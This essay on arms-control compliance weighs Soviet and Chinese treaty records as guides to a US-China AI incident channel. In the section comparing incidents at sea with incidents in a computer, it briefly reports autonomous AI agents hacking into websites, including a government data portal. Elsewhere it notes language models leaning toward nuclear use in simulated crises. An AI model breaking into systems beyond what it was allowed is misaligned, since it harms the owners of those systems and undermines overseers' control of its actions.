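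The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked worst where the two countries disagreed about where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed, to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped both of them. Washington protested that the bumping was dangerous and illegal, and Moscow answered that the Americans had violated its border. Rules about safe distances could not resolve that dispute, because the Soviet Union objected to the American ships being there at all.

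### Why cheating was not worth much

A country may gain an advantage in war by secretly building missiles that a treaty bans, but it seems to have little to gain by secretly violating a hotline agreement. It can lie over the hotline, as Brezhnev did in 1979, but it could tell the same lie through an ambassador. If it refused to answer, the caller would notice immediately.

Violations at sea are just as obvious. The crew of the other ship is watching, usually with a camera. It can also retaliate the next day, since the same maneuvers frighten both American and Soviet sailors. By 1972 the Soviet navy was sailing far from home and had as much to lose from collisions as the American navy. The agreement was therefore largely self-enforcing and didn't need satellites or inspectors.

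The two camps in the AI debate hardly disagree about the hotline, because a hawk who is certain that Beijing would cheat on a treaty can still want a way to tell Beijing that an American drone has malfunctioned. Even R Street, which opposes binding limits, praises the hotline.

This is also why accepting a hotline is such weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose an American analyst thinks it equally likely that Beijing wants limits on dangerous AI and that it only wants time to catch up. A hotline is useful to both kinds of government, so the analyst might expect the sincere one to accept it 95 percent of the time and the insincere one 90 percent. When Beijing accepts, the analyst's estimate that it is sincere should rise from 50 percent to about 51.

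An offer to let foreign monitors into Chinese data centers would be stronger evidence of sincerity, because it would be harder for a government that planned to cheat to make. Suppose a sincere government would make the offer 30 percent of the time and an insincere one 5 percent. Starting from a 50 percent estimate that China is sincere, an offer would raise the estimate to about 86 percent. The lack of one would lower it only to about 42 percent, since even a sincere government has secrets it wants to protect. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give the same pattern.

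Moscow signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement about six weeks after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It largely kept the naval agreement while violating the convention on an enormous scale. An American who had watched Soviet captains become more careful could not have inferred from their conduct whether Moscow was complying with the convention.

Lonergan, whose War on the Rocks article classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, writes that such measures may also give early warning, since a departure from agreed behavior can be a sign that something has changed. If a navy that has observed the rules for years suddenly starts aiming its guns, the other side should wonder why. This works only after a long period of normal behavior, which Washington and Beijing have not had.

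### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defense ministries since 2008. China has repeatedly declined to use them when the United States most wanted to talk.

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. American officials spent the first hours calling Chinese counterparts, who did not answer. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, complained afterward that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer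 the phone when very difficult issues came up.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defense ministry said the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

Ruhl gives one counterexample, in which the Chinese took the call. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military was seriously worried about a surprise American attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defense line to reassure his counterpart, allegedly promising to call ahead if an attack were coming. This was also the only one of the four cases in which there was no public quarrel and China was the side that was afraid.

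The US-China naval agreements have a similar record. A 1998 agreement set up regular talks on safety at sea but contained no rules of conduct like those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. In 2014 the two defense ministries signed rules for encounters between ships, and they extended them to aircraft the next year. These rules cover much of the same ground as the Soviet agreement but are not legally binding. Even so, the Pentagon said in October 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. China suspended the regular maritime talks in August 2022 to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only after Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

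Americans often take all this as a sign of bad faith or poor organization. There is something to the second charge, since few Chinese officers would speak to Washington in a crisis before the Party leadership had settled on a position. But Chinese officials and scholars also give reasons that make sense from their side of the Pacific:

- American ships and aircraft operate close to China, while Chinese forces seldom operate close to the United States. Li Shangfu, then defense minister, said in 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign militaries to stay away. Rules that make American surveillance safer also make it easier to continue.
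- Some uncertainty is useful to the weaker side. An American captain who is confident that a phone call can contain any collision may take more risks.
- Refusing to talk is one of the few protests available that cost Beijing little. Washington plainly wants the calls, so withholding them has some value.

The first reason probably explains most of the difference from the Soviet case. The 1972 agreement lasted because each navy could retaliate in kind. Off the Chinese coast, the vulnerable forces are mostly American, and Beijing may see harassing American planes as a low-risk way to discourage their flights. The closest Soviet parallel is the Crimean incident of 1988, when Moscow also believed it was defending its own waters.

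The United States and China have also never gone through a nuclear crisis together like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Ruhl sees China's habit of ignoring crisis lines as a reason to work harder on them. That is reasonable for a measure that requires so little, but judging by this record, a US-China agreement that depended on someone in Beijing answering promptly would be unlikely to work.

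### Talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden.

That November the two presidents did affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to War on the Rocks. The promise required little of either government, because neither is known to have planned to give a machine that decision, and neither can check the other's command system. It also does not address the more likely danger that AI will distort a human decision, which Lonergan points out it could do by misreading an attack warning or by favoring escalation when officers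 ask it for options. Some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have leaned toward nuclear use in simulated crises. Humans were presumably in control throughout the American operation against Iran in spring 2026, when, according to Lonergan, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

Official talks on AI resumed in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held within their eighth round of trade consultations.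 The ministry apparently either overlooked the earlier talks in Geneva or counted them as a separate series.

Trump and Xi approved the plan later that month in Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The US gave nearly the same account but called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which, given the history, may matter more than the AI channel.

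When Trump announced the cooperation, he made clear that he was not offering restraint. He told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead, and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. This hawkish position was compatible with the agreement because the agreement affected nothing he wanted to protect.

The plans for November were somewhat more ambitious. In October 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a country must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it does not. In a speech on November 10, Bessent gave a less demanding list. He expected the two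 countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The stricter reporting rules, with deadlines and penalties, came from a Chinese outlet that cited people close to the Chinese negotiators but does not speak for them. Proposing such rules would also be much easier for China than following them.

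Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination on AI to prevent safety risks, according to Chinese state media as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump, who had rejected the idea of putting on brakes two months earlier, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the understanding on human involvement in military operations, but also that American companies had to keep their lead as a defense against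 "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

The November exchange was scheduled for after the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both governments had confirmed it for November 27, again under the trade talks. By November 24, three days before it was due, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri had already proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that later rounds cover what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would begin to regulate the technology itself, which no agreement signed so far does.

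### An incident at sea and an incident in a computer

Several people have proposed the naval agreement as a model for AI. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, suggested an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" based on it, to cover military systems that act without a human operator. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has praised the 1972 agreement as a way to manage the US-China rivalry in general. Ruhl prefers the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. His version would also require each country to notify the other before a major AI training run or the deployment of a new military system that uses AI.

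Advance notice of training runs would require much more disclosure than a hotline. A missile test is visible anyway, so announcing it reveals little, but a government could gain by hiding a planned training run, which can be one of a country's most valuable secrets. Trump's refusal to "open it up" suggests Washington would resist such notice as much as Beijing would.

Lonergan is cautious about the comparison for reasons that apply to any such measure. Governments can easily drop voluntary promises, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Negotiators may also value the talks for their own sake and lose sight of the danger the talks were meant to reduce. She still thinks a narrow, well-designed channel would be better than none, partly because she considers AI arms control a poor prospect. AI has too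 many civilian uses, it changes too fast, and neither government wants to reveal what its systems can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Self-enforcement is also weaker for AI incidents than for naval ones. When two destroyers collide, both crews know it happened and which ships were involved. When an AI agent breaks into a power company's network, the victim may not notice for weeks, and may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists piece quoted in the same article, Christopher LaRoche asked how either government could convince the other that a similar intrusion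 was not deliberate.

A channel helps with that only if the person receiving the call believes the caller. A government that had ordered an attack could use the line to blame a runaway system, so the other side might disbelieve an honest warning. To be convincing, the caller would probably have to share technical records, such as logs of the agent's instructions, and those records may contain company secrets. The 1967 message about the *Liberty* was easier to believe because Soviet ships and planes in the area could watch where the American aircraft went.

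Unlike the hotline, an incident channel also requires governments to volunteer embarrassing news. Communist governments have done badly at this. Moscow lied about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for thirteen years. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, it said nothing to other countries for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Chinese officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003. But within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments, including the Soviet one, responded by adopting a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. In both countries, private companies run most of the systems that might go wrong, and they have their own reasons to keep incidents from their governments, which then cannot report them.

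Even the meaning of "incident" is unsettled. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same preview of the talks, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Lonergan notes that Beijing also treats AI as a risk to the Party's hold on power, so its list of incidents might include a foreign chatbot that spreads political criticism, which Washington would never accept as a safety matter. The admirals who wrote the 1972 rules also ran the yearly reviews and knew what a dangerous pass looked like, while the leaders of the AI talks are a Treasury secretary and a vice premier who handles trade.

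## China's own record on weapons agreements

Arguments about whether Beijing would keep an AI agreement often start from the Soviet record, which is odd because China has its own. It has belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1984, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Yet Dodge and Hochberg, who predict that Beijing would cheat, cite its conduct under trade agreements. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy in Joe Biden's National Security Council, makes a more relevant charge in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that China's "track record of abiding by arms control commitments it does make is poor", but doesn't say which commitments he means.

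There are still some reasons to study the Soviet record. No treaty has ever limited the size of China's nuclear arsenal, so nobody has seen how China behaves under such a limit. No Chinese official has published internal papers like those that show what Soviet leaders knew about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Most of the evidence against China comes from the US government, which is its rival and has been wrong before. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none.

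### Bombs and missiles for Pakistan

In the early 1980s, China gave Pakistan the design of a nuclear bomb that China had already tested. This is the most harmful thing China is known to have done in this field, though it probably broke no treaty. Libya, which had bought a copy of the design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, handed the documents to American and British officials two decades later, and some of the notes were in Chinese. In an account that the Washington Post published in 2009, Khan wrote that China had also supplied 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs. This claim is less certain than the transfer of the design, because Khan was under house arrest when he wrote it and had reasons to spread the blame.

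China was not then a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had long denounced as discriminatory. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. If Khan was right, the statement was false about the recent past, though as a promise it applied only to the future.

In 1994 and 1995, after China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to A.Q. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan, which used them in centrifuges that enrich uranium. The treaty prohibits selling specialized nuclear equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can monitor the material the equipment processes, and inspectors had no access to Khan's laboratory. China said its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan was peaceful. The United States considered sanctions,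 then accepted that it had no proof that senior Chinese officials had approved the sale. In May 1996, China publicly promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. The sale is well established, but what China's leaders knew about it is not. If they didn't know, their inability to control a state nuclear company would still be a reason to doubt China's reliability as a treaty partner.

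Missile exports are where China's record looks worst. The commitments concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which a group of countries, now 35, restrict their exports of missiles and missile parts. The regime is voluntary and has no way to verify compliance, as the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) explains. China never became a member, but it repeatedly promised Washington to follow some or all of the rules. Shirley Kan, who tracked Chinese weapons exports for the Congressional Research Service, traced what followed:

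- In February 1992 China promised in writing to observe the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions. American intelligence agencies concluded that China shipped about 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan later that year.
- In October 1994, after new sanctions, China promised not to export missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. Chinese experts then reportedly helped Pakistan build a missile factory.
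- In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The following September, Washington sanctioned a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile program.

China denied breaking these promises. In 1992 it could argue that the M-11 was under the range limit, because it advertised the missile as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometers. Americans answered that the same missile would fly farther with a lighter load. The 1994 agreement adopted their reading by referring to a missile's "inherent" capability, so China could still deny the facts but no longer dispute how the limit was defined.

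The exports did become smaller and less direct. As far as outsiders know, China stopped selling complete missiles of this type, and in 2002 it published a list of missile technology that companies could export only with a license. But companies continued to break the rules. In 2021 the United States sanctioned three Chinese entities for supplying goods that could help missile programs in Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022).

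### One convention with inspectors and one without

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare any stockpiles and past production, and lets inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants. China declared former production facilities when it joined, and the convention's inspectors have since made several hundred visits to Chinese sites without reporting a violation. In April 2022, the State Department listed Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as violating the convention, but not China.

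In November 2024, American officials raised suspicions about China's interest in toxins and in "pharmaceutical based agents", drugs that could incapacitate people. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States, has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, which would send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice. China also gains directly from the convention, because it obliges Japan to find and destroy the chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War. So China has done well under inspection, but on a treaty that required little sacrifice from it.

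The BWC has no inspectors, and China's record under it is less clear. The State Department's April 2025 report assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and that it reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague, ricin and other agents. If the dates are right, the program outlasted China's accession in 1984. An earlier edition said that offensive work continued until 1987, according to The Washington Times (2022).

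The public evidence for those three years is thin. The 2025 report says that China's production, at one plant in Beijing and another in Lingbao, came before it signed the convention in 1972, although it was the government in Taiwan, not the People's Republic, that signed that year. Production before 1972 would not have broken any Chinese promise. The convention did require China to destroy anything left over when it joined in 1984, and the department says it has too little information to tell whether that happened.

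China has submitted the Biological Weapons Convention's voluntary yearly declarations since 1989 and has never admitted to an offensive program in them. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites a 2021 biosecurity law that bans developing, making or possessing biological weapons. The Soviet Union also publicly opposed biological weapons, so such a law is weak evidence of compliance.

The newer issue is toxins from marine animals. The State Department says that Chinese military medical institutions do research on them that could have weapons uses, and that China omits such work from its declarations. The department calls this a "concern", its term for cases where it has reason for suspicion but has reached no conclusion. By contrast, it says that Russia and North Korea are in "violation". Hawks who cite the report as proof of a secret Chinese Biopreparat therefore claim more than the department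 does.

American and Chinese officials used to discuss these questions. Richard Stone's article for *Science*, reprinted by Portside as *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, describes how the talks failed. A former US defense official told Stone that the dialogue had been good until 2019, when the Americans asked about marine neurotoxins in military laboratories. The Chinese side responded by making accusations about American germ weapons and broke off the talks. This account rests on one unnamed participant. Separately, the State Department reported that Chinese officials did not appear for a video meeting, citing technical problems. According to The Washington Times (2021), this was their first refusal in four years. They refused again the next year.

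The refusal doesn't show that the laboratories were making weapons. A Chinese military with nothing to hide might still have resented the questions, especially once the two governments were blaming each other for COVID-19. But the convention gives a suspicious country few ways to resolve its doubts besides such conversations, so by ending them China removed most of the ways it could have been cleared.

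### A tremor near Lop Nur

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after the last of its 45 acknowledged nuclear tests. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which cannot take effect until they and seven other countries do. Until then, signatories have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which is weaker than the treaty's full ban on testing. China has declared a voluntary moratorium on testing.

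On February 6, 2026, the American undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. A 2019 American report had raised only "concerns". DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT and had hidden its explosions by "decoupling", or testing in an underground cavity, a method discussed in the test-ban debate of the early 1960s.

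Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, was much less certain. It first said that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. After Yeaw spoke, it said the stations had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause (CTBTO, 2026). The network reliably identifies explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller. Their estimated positions were more than 100 kilometers from the test site, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving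 the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests*.

Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The signal had strong compression waves relative to its shear waves, as explosions often do, but small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them. One station also can't fix a location precisely, so the signal's estimated distance from Lop Nur does not rule out a test there.

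*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR put the tremor's size at 3 to 15 tons. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report that found decoupling in hard rock, like that at Lop Nur, reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. Multiplying the two ranges gives an actual yield of 60 to 600 tons. That would fit DiNanno's account, but only if the tremor was an explosion and China had managed to decouple it, which is technically difficult.

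Other kinds of evidence haven't settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive. The United States has not announced any detection of radioactive particles, which would be direct evidence. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), seismologist Ivan Kitov searched three days of monitoring data with a more sensitive method and found 30 small events across the wider region, 12 of them on June 22. Most occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggested to him that many were mining blasts. The alleged test, at 9:18, falls within those hours. Yeaw told a UN-backed conference that the signal looked like a single explosion, not mining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

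China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, which Trump had ordered the previous October. The timing of the charge is awkward for Washington because the State Department, in its unclassified report of April 2025, almost five years after the tremor, identified no new issues with China's testing moratorium, though it repeated older concerns. The classified version may have contained more. Yeaw would not say whether the government had other intelligence.

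China has a motive to test. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests, far more than China, so Chinese designers would learn more than American ones from each new test, and China is expanding its arsenal quickly. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment takes the accusation seriously partly because China has been so active at the test site. The treaty also leaves some room for legal disagreement. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis notes in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that it never defines an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small nuclear chain reactions. Liang writes that all the countries that negotiated the treaty understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. A 60-ton blast would be hard to defend under either reading.

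Washington could ask for an on-site inspection near the source of the tremor if the treaty were in force, but China and the United States are among the countries keeping it from taking effect. Closer seismic stations could also have helped, but Yeaw says China refused to allow them as near to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own site in Nevada. Although the accusation is plausible, the public evidence cannot support it.

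### The promise about hacking

The closest precedent for an AI agreement concerns hacking. On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to benefit its companies. Both countries could still spy on each other's ministries and armies. The agreement had no inspectors, and whether a theft violated it depended on the motive. Stealing an aircraft design could be legitimate if done for military intelligence but forbidden if done to help a manufacturer.

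China made the promise under pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it let newspapers know that it was preparing sanctions. Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington to head off the sanctions.

FireEye, an American security company, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by the 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by roughly 90 percent in the two years since mid-2014. The decline began a year before the promise, so the promise can't have started it. FireEye also credited American indictments, public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reorganization of the military, which brought freelance hacking by officers under control. The company counted only intrusions that its own staff and customers found, so hackers getting better at avoiding detection would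 also have lowered the count.

How long the restraint lasted is also in dispute. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, said within a month that hackers linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American technology and drug companies. Most American officials thought the promise had some effect for a year or two. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the promise allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for years on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department said this violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing accused Washington of fabricating the case.

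Those charges never went to trial because the accused men stayed in China. But the United States and several other governments publicly blamed the same group, and the case that China eventually broke this promise is fairly strong. By then Trump had started a trade war, so Beijing could no longer expect good behavior in cyberspace to spare it from American penalties.

McGuire accuses Beijing of an aggressive campaign to steal American AI technology through chip smuggling and "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The 2015 promise does not cover chip smuggling. It might cover distillation if the government knowingly supported it and if copying a model's answers counts as theft of trade secrets, but negotiators in 2015 had no reason to settle either point.

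### Limits that China never accepted

Much of the American criticism of China on arms control concerns agreements it has refused to sign. China never joined the INF Treaty, so its large force of medium-range missiles did not violate it. It has also not agreed to any limit on nuclear warheads. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2019 to around 600 and will exceed 1,000 by 2030.

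Since 2019 Washington has asked China to join nuclear talks with Russia. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that China's ambassador Shen Jian called the demand "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" in February 2026. He argued that China's arsenal is not on the same scale. The United States and Russia have around 4,000 warheads each, according to Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. Equal limits would therefore either let China expand its arsenal several times over or require enormous American and Russian cuts.

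The argument is reasonable, but Beijing has changed its conditions. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join in reductions once the two superpowers had stopped testing and cut their arsenals by half. They later cut far more than half and stopped announced testing, but by then China was asking for "drastic" reductions without giving a number. A condition for joining talks isn't a treaty obligation, and the offer had other terms. Still, anyone negotiating with Beijing over AI should expect that a promise to accept limits after catching up might be worth little.

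Talks between only the United States and China have not gone much better. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, for the first time in almost five years. In July 2024 China suspended the talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Shen again refused three-way negotiations in February 2026, although an American delegation was due to meet the Chinese one in Geneva that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026).

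Hawks can fairly complain that China is expanding its arsenal while declining to negotiate, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member to negotiate in good faith toward ending the nuclear arms race. But the treaty sets no deadline or numerical limit, and countries without nuclear weapons have made the same complaint about Washington and Moscow for decades. Refusing a limit is also different from accepting it and cheating. China's refusal is bad news for anyone hoping for an AI treaty, but a government that planned to sign and cheat would have less reason to refuse so openly.

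### Is the record "poor"?

McGuire's word fits the missile promises and, after the first year or two, the hacking promise. It probably fits the ring magnets too. India would add the agreements it made with China in 1993 and 1996, in which China agreed to keep military forces near their disputed border low and to avoid large exercises there. In 2020 China massed troops along the border, and a brawl that June killed 20 Indian soldiers. India accused China of breaking both agreements, while China said Indian troops had crossed the border first.

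"Cheating" doesn't describe China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the public evidence is too weak to support the charge on germ weapons or nuclear testing. In 1997 China signed an agreement with Russia and three Central Asian neighbors that capped troops and heavy weapons within 100 kilometers of their borders and let each side inspect the other. The agreement gets little attention in Washington, and outsiders know little about how the inspections went, but none of the other four countries seems to have publicly accused China of cheating.

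China's record is worst on informal promises, usually made under threat of sanctions, about activities that companies or intelligence agencies could carry out at some distance from the leadership. Its record is better under binding agreements with inspectors, but in most of those cases it also had little reason to cheat. It wanted quiet borders with Russia and had little use for chemical weapons, whereas missile sales earned money and helped an ally against India. There are too few cases to tell whether inspections or weak incentives to cheat explain the better record.

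This record is fairly consistent with R Street's rule that governments cheat where nobody can verify. It fits Dodge and Hochberg's claim less well, since the same Party governed China throughout. McGuire expects that Beijing would be far more likely to comply with an AI agreement if it feared detection and reprisal by a United States with a wide lead. The 2015 promise gives him some support, because China seems to have restrained its hackers while sanctions were a real threat. But it also suggests that Beijing would need to gain something by complying. It was to be spared those sanctions in return for restraint, and the restraint faded around the time Washington began penalizing China anyway.

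## Why the Soviet Union kept some agreements and broke others

In July 1988, American inspectors began measuring the railcars that left the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, as the INF Treaty allowed. At the same time, Soviet scientists were still developing the germ weapons that Moscow had promised never to make under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Some of the same officials were involved in both matters. Eduard Shevardnadze, for example, argued for admitting the missile inspectors and later lied to James Baker about the germ program. Anyone who uses the Soviet record to predict what Beijing would do has to explain why Moscow kept one agreement while breaking the other.

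Seven limits that Moscow accepted make a fair comparison. Two of them cover nuclear tests. The 1963 ban left underground tests legal, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped them at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the 1974 treaty until 1990, but both said they would observe the cap. The entries for what cheating would have gained are judgments, because nobody can measure it.

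| Agreement | What it limited | How the Americans checked | What cheating would have gained | How long detection took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | Air samples, satellites and other sensors | Little, since underground tests stayed legal | Days, for a test in the air | Moscow moved its tests underground |
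| BWC, 1972 | All germ weapons | Ordinary intelligence only | A surprise weapon for a major war | About 9 years for strong suspicion, about 18 for the true scale | Private protests, a Russian confession in 1992, military laboratories still closed |
| ABM Treaty, 1972: main limit | Nationwide missile defenses | Satellites and radars | A shield, at the price of a race against a richer rival | No violation; building one would have taken years | Neither country built one |
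| ABM Treaty, 1972: radar rule | Early-warning radars away from the border | Satellites | A cheaper building site | Two years or slightly more after construction began | Six years of denials, then dismantling |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous maneuvers near ships | The other ship's crew | Little | None | Fewer incidents, with lapses such as the 1988 collisions off Crimea |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union | Full-size tests of larger warheads | No violation shown | American accusations that later evidence undercut |
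| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Inventories, inspectors and satellites | Little, since long-range missiles could hit the same targets | No clear violation; 72 missiles given to allies surfaced after about four years | Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles |

### Character, verification and interest

Dodge and Hochberg attribute Soviet cheating to the absence of the rule of law. The rule of law was absent in all seven rows of the table, so this cannot explain why Moscow broke the BWC and the radar rule but mostly kept the other limits. Its absence did make lying easy, and may explain how Moscow could hide a program as large as Biopreparat for so long.

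Dodge and Hochberg add that a cheater learns more about the banned weapons than the countries that comply do. Soviet scientists gained this knowledge advantage in germ weapons, although the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of older strains.

R Street's rule that governments cheat where nobody can verify compliance explains the Soviet record better. Moscow broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but destroyed missiles as the INF Treaty required, under the most inspection of any of these agreements. Baker finds a similar pattern in nuclear agreements generally. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

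But two cases in the table don't fit the rule that Moscow cheated when it could avoid detection. It built the Krasnoyarsk radar where satellites were bound to see it. It also seems to have respected the 150-kiloton cap, even though American seismologists could easily have misjudged a test's yield by a factor of two. A government that cheated wherever it could would have tested at 250 kilotons and attributed the stronger seismic signal to local geology.

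Verification was also partly Moscow's choice. Soviet negotiators insisted on a Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors and later accepted inspectors for the missiles they had agreed to scrap. If a government admits inspectors mainly where it already intends to comply, compliance will be higher under well-verified agreements even if the inspections don't deter cheating.

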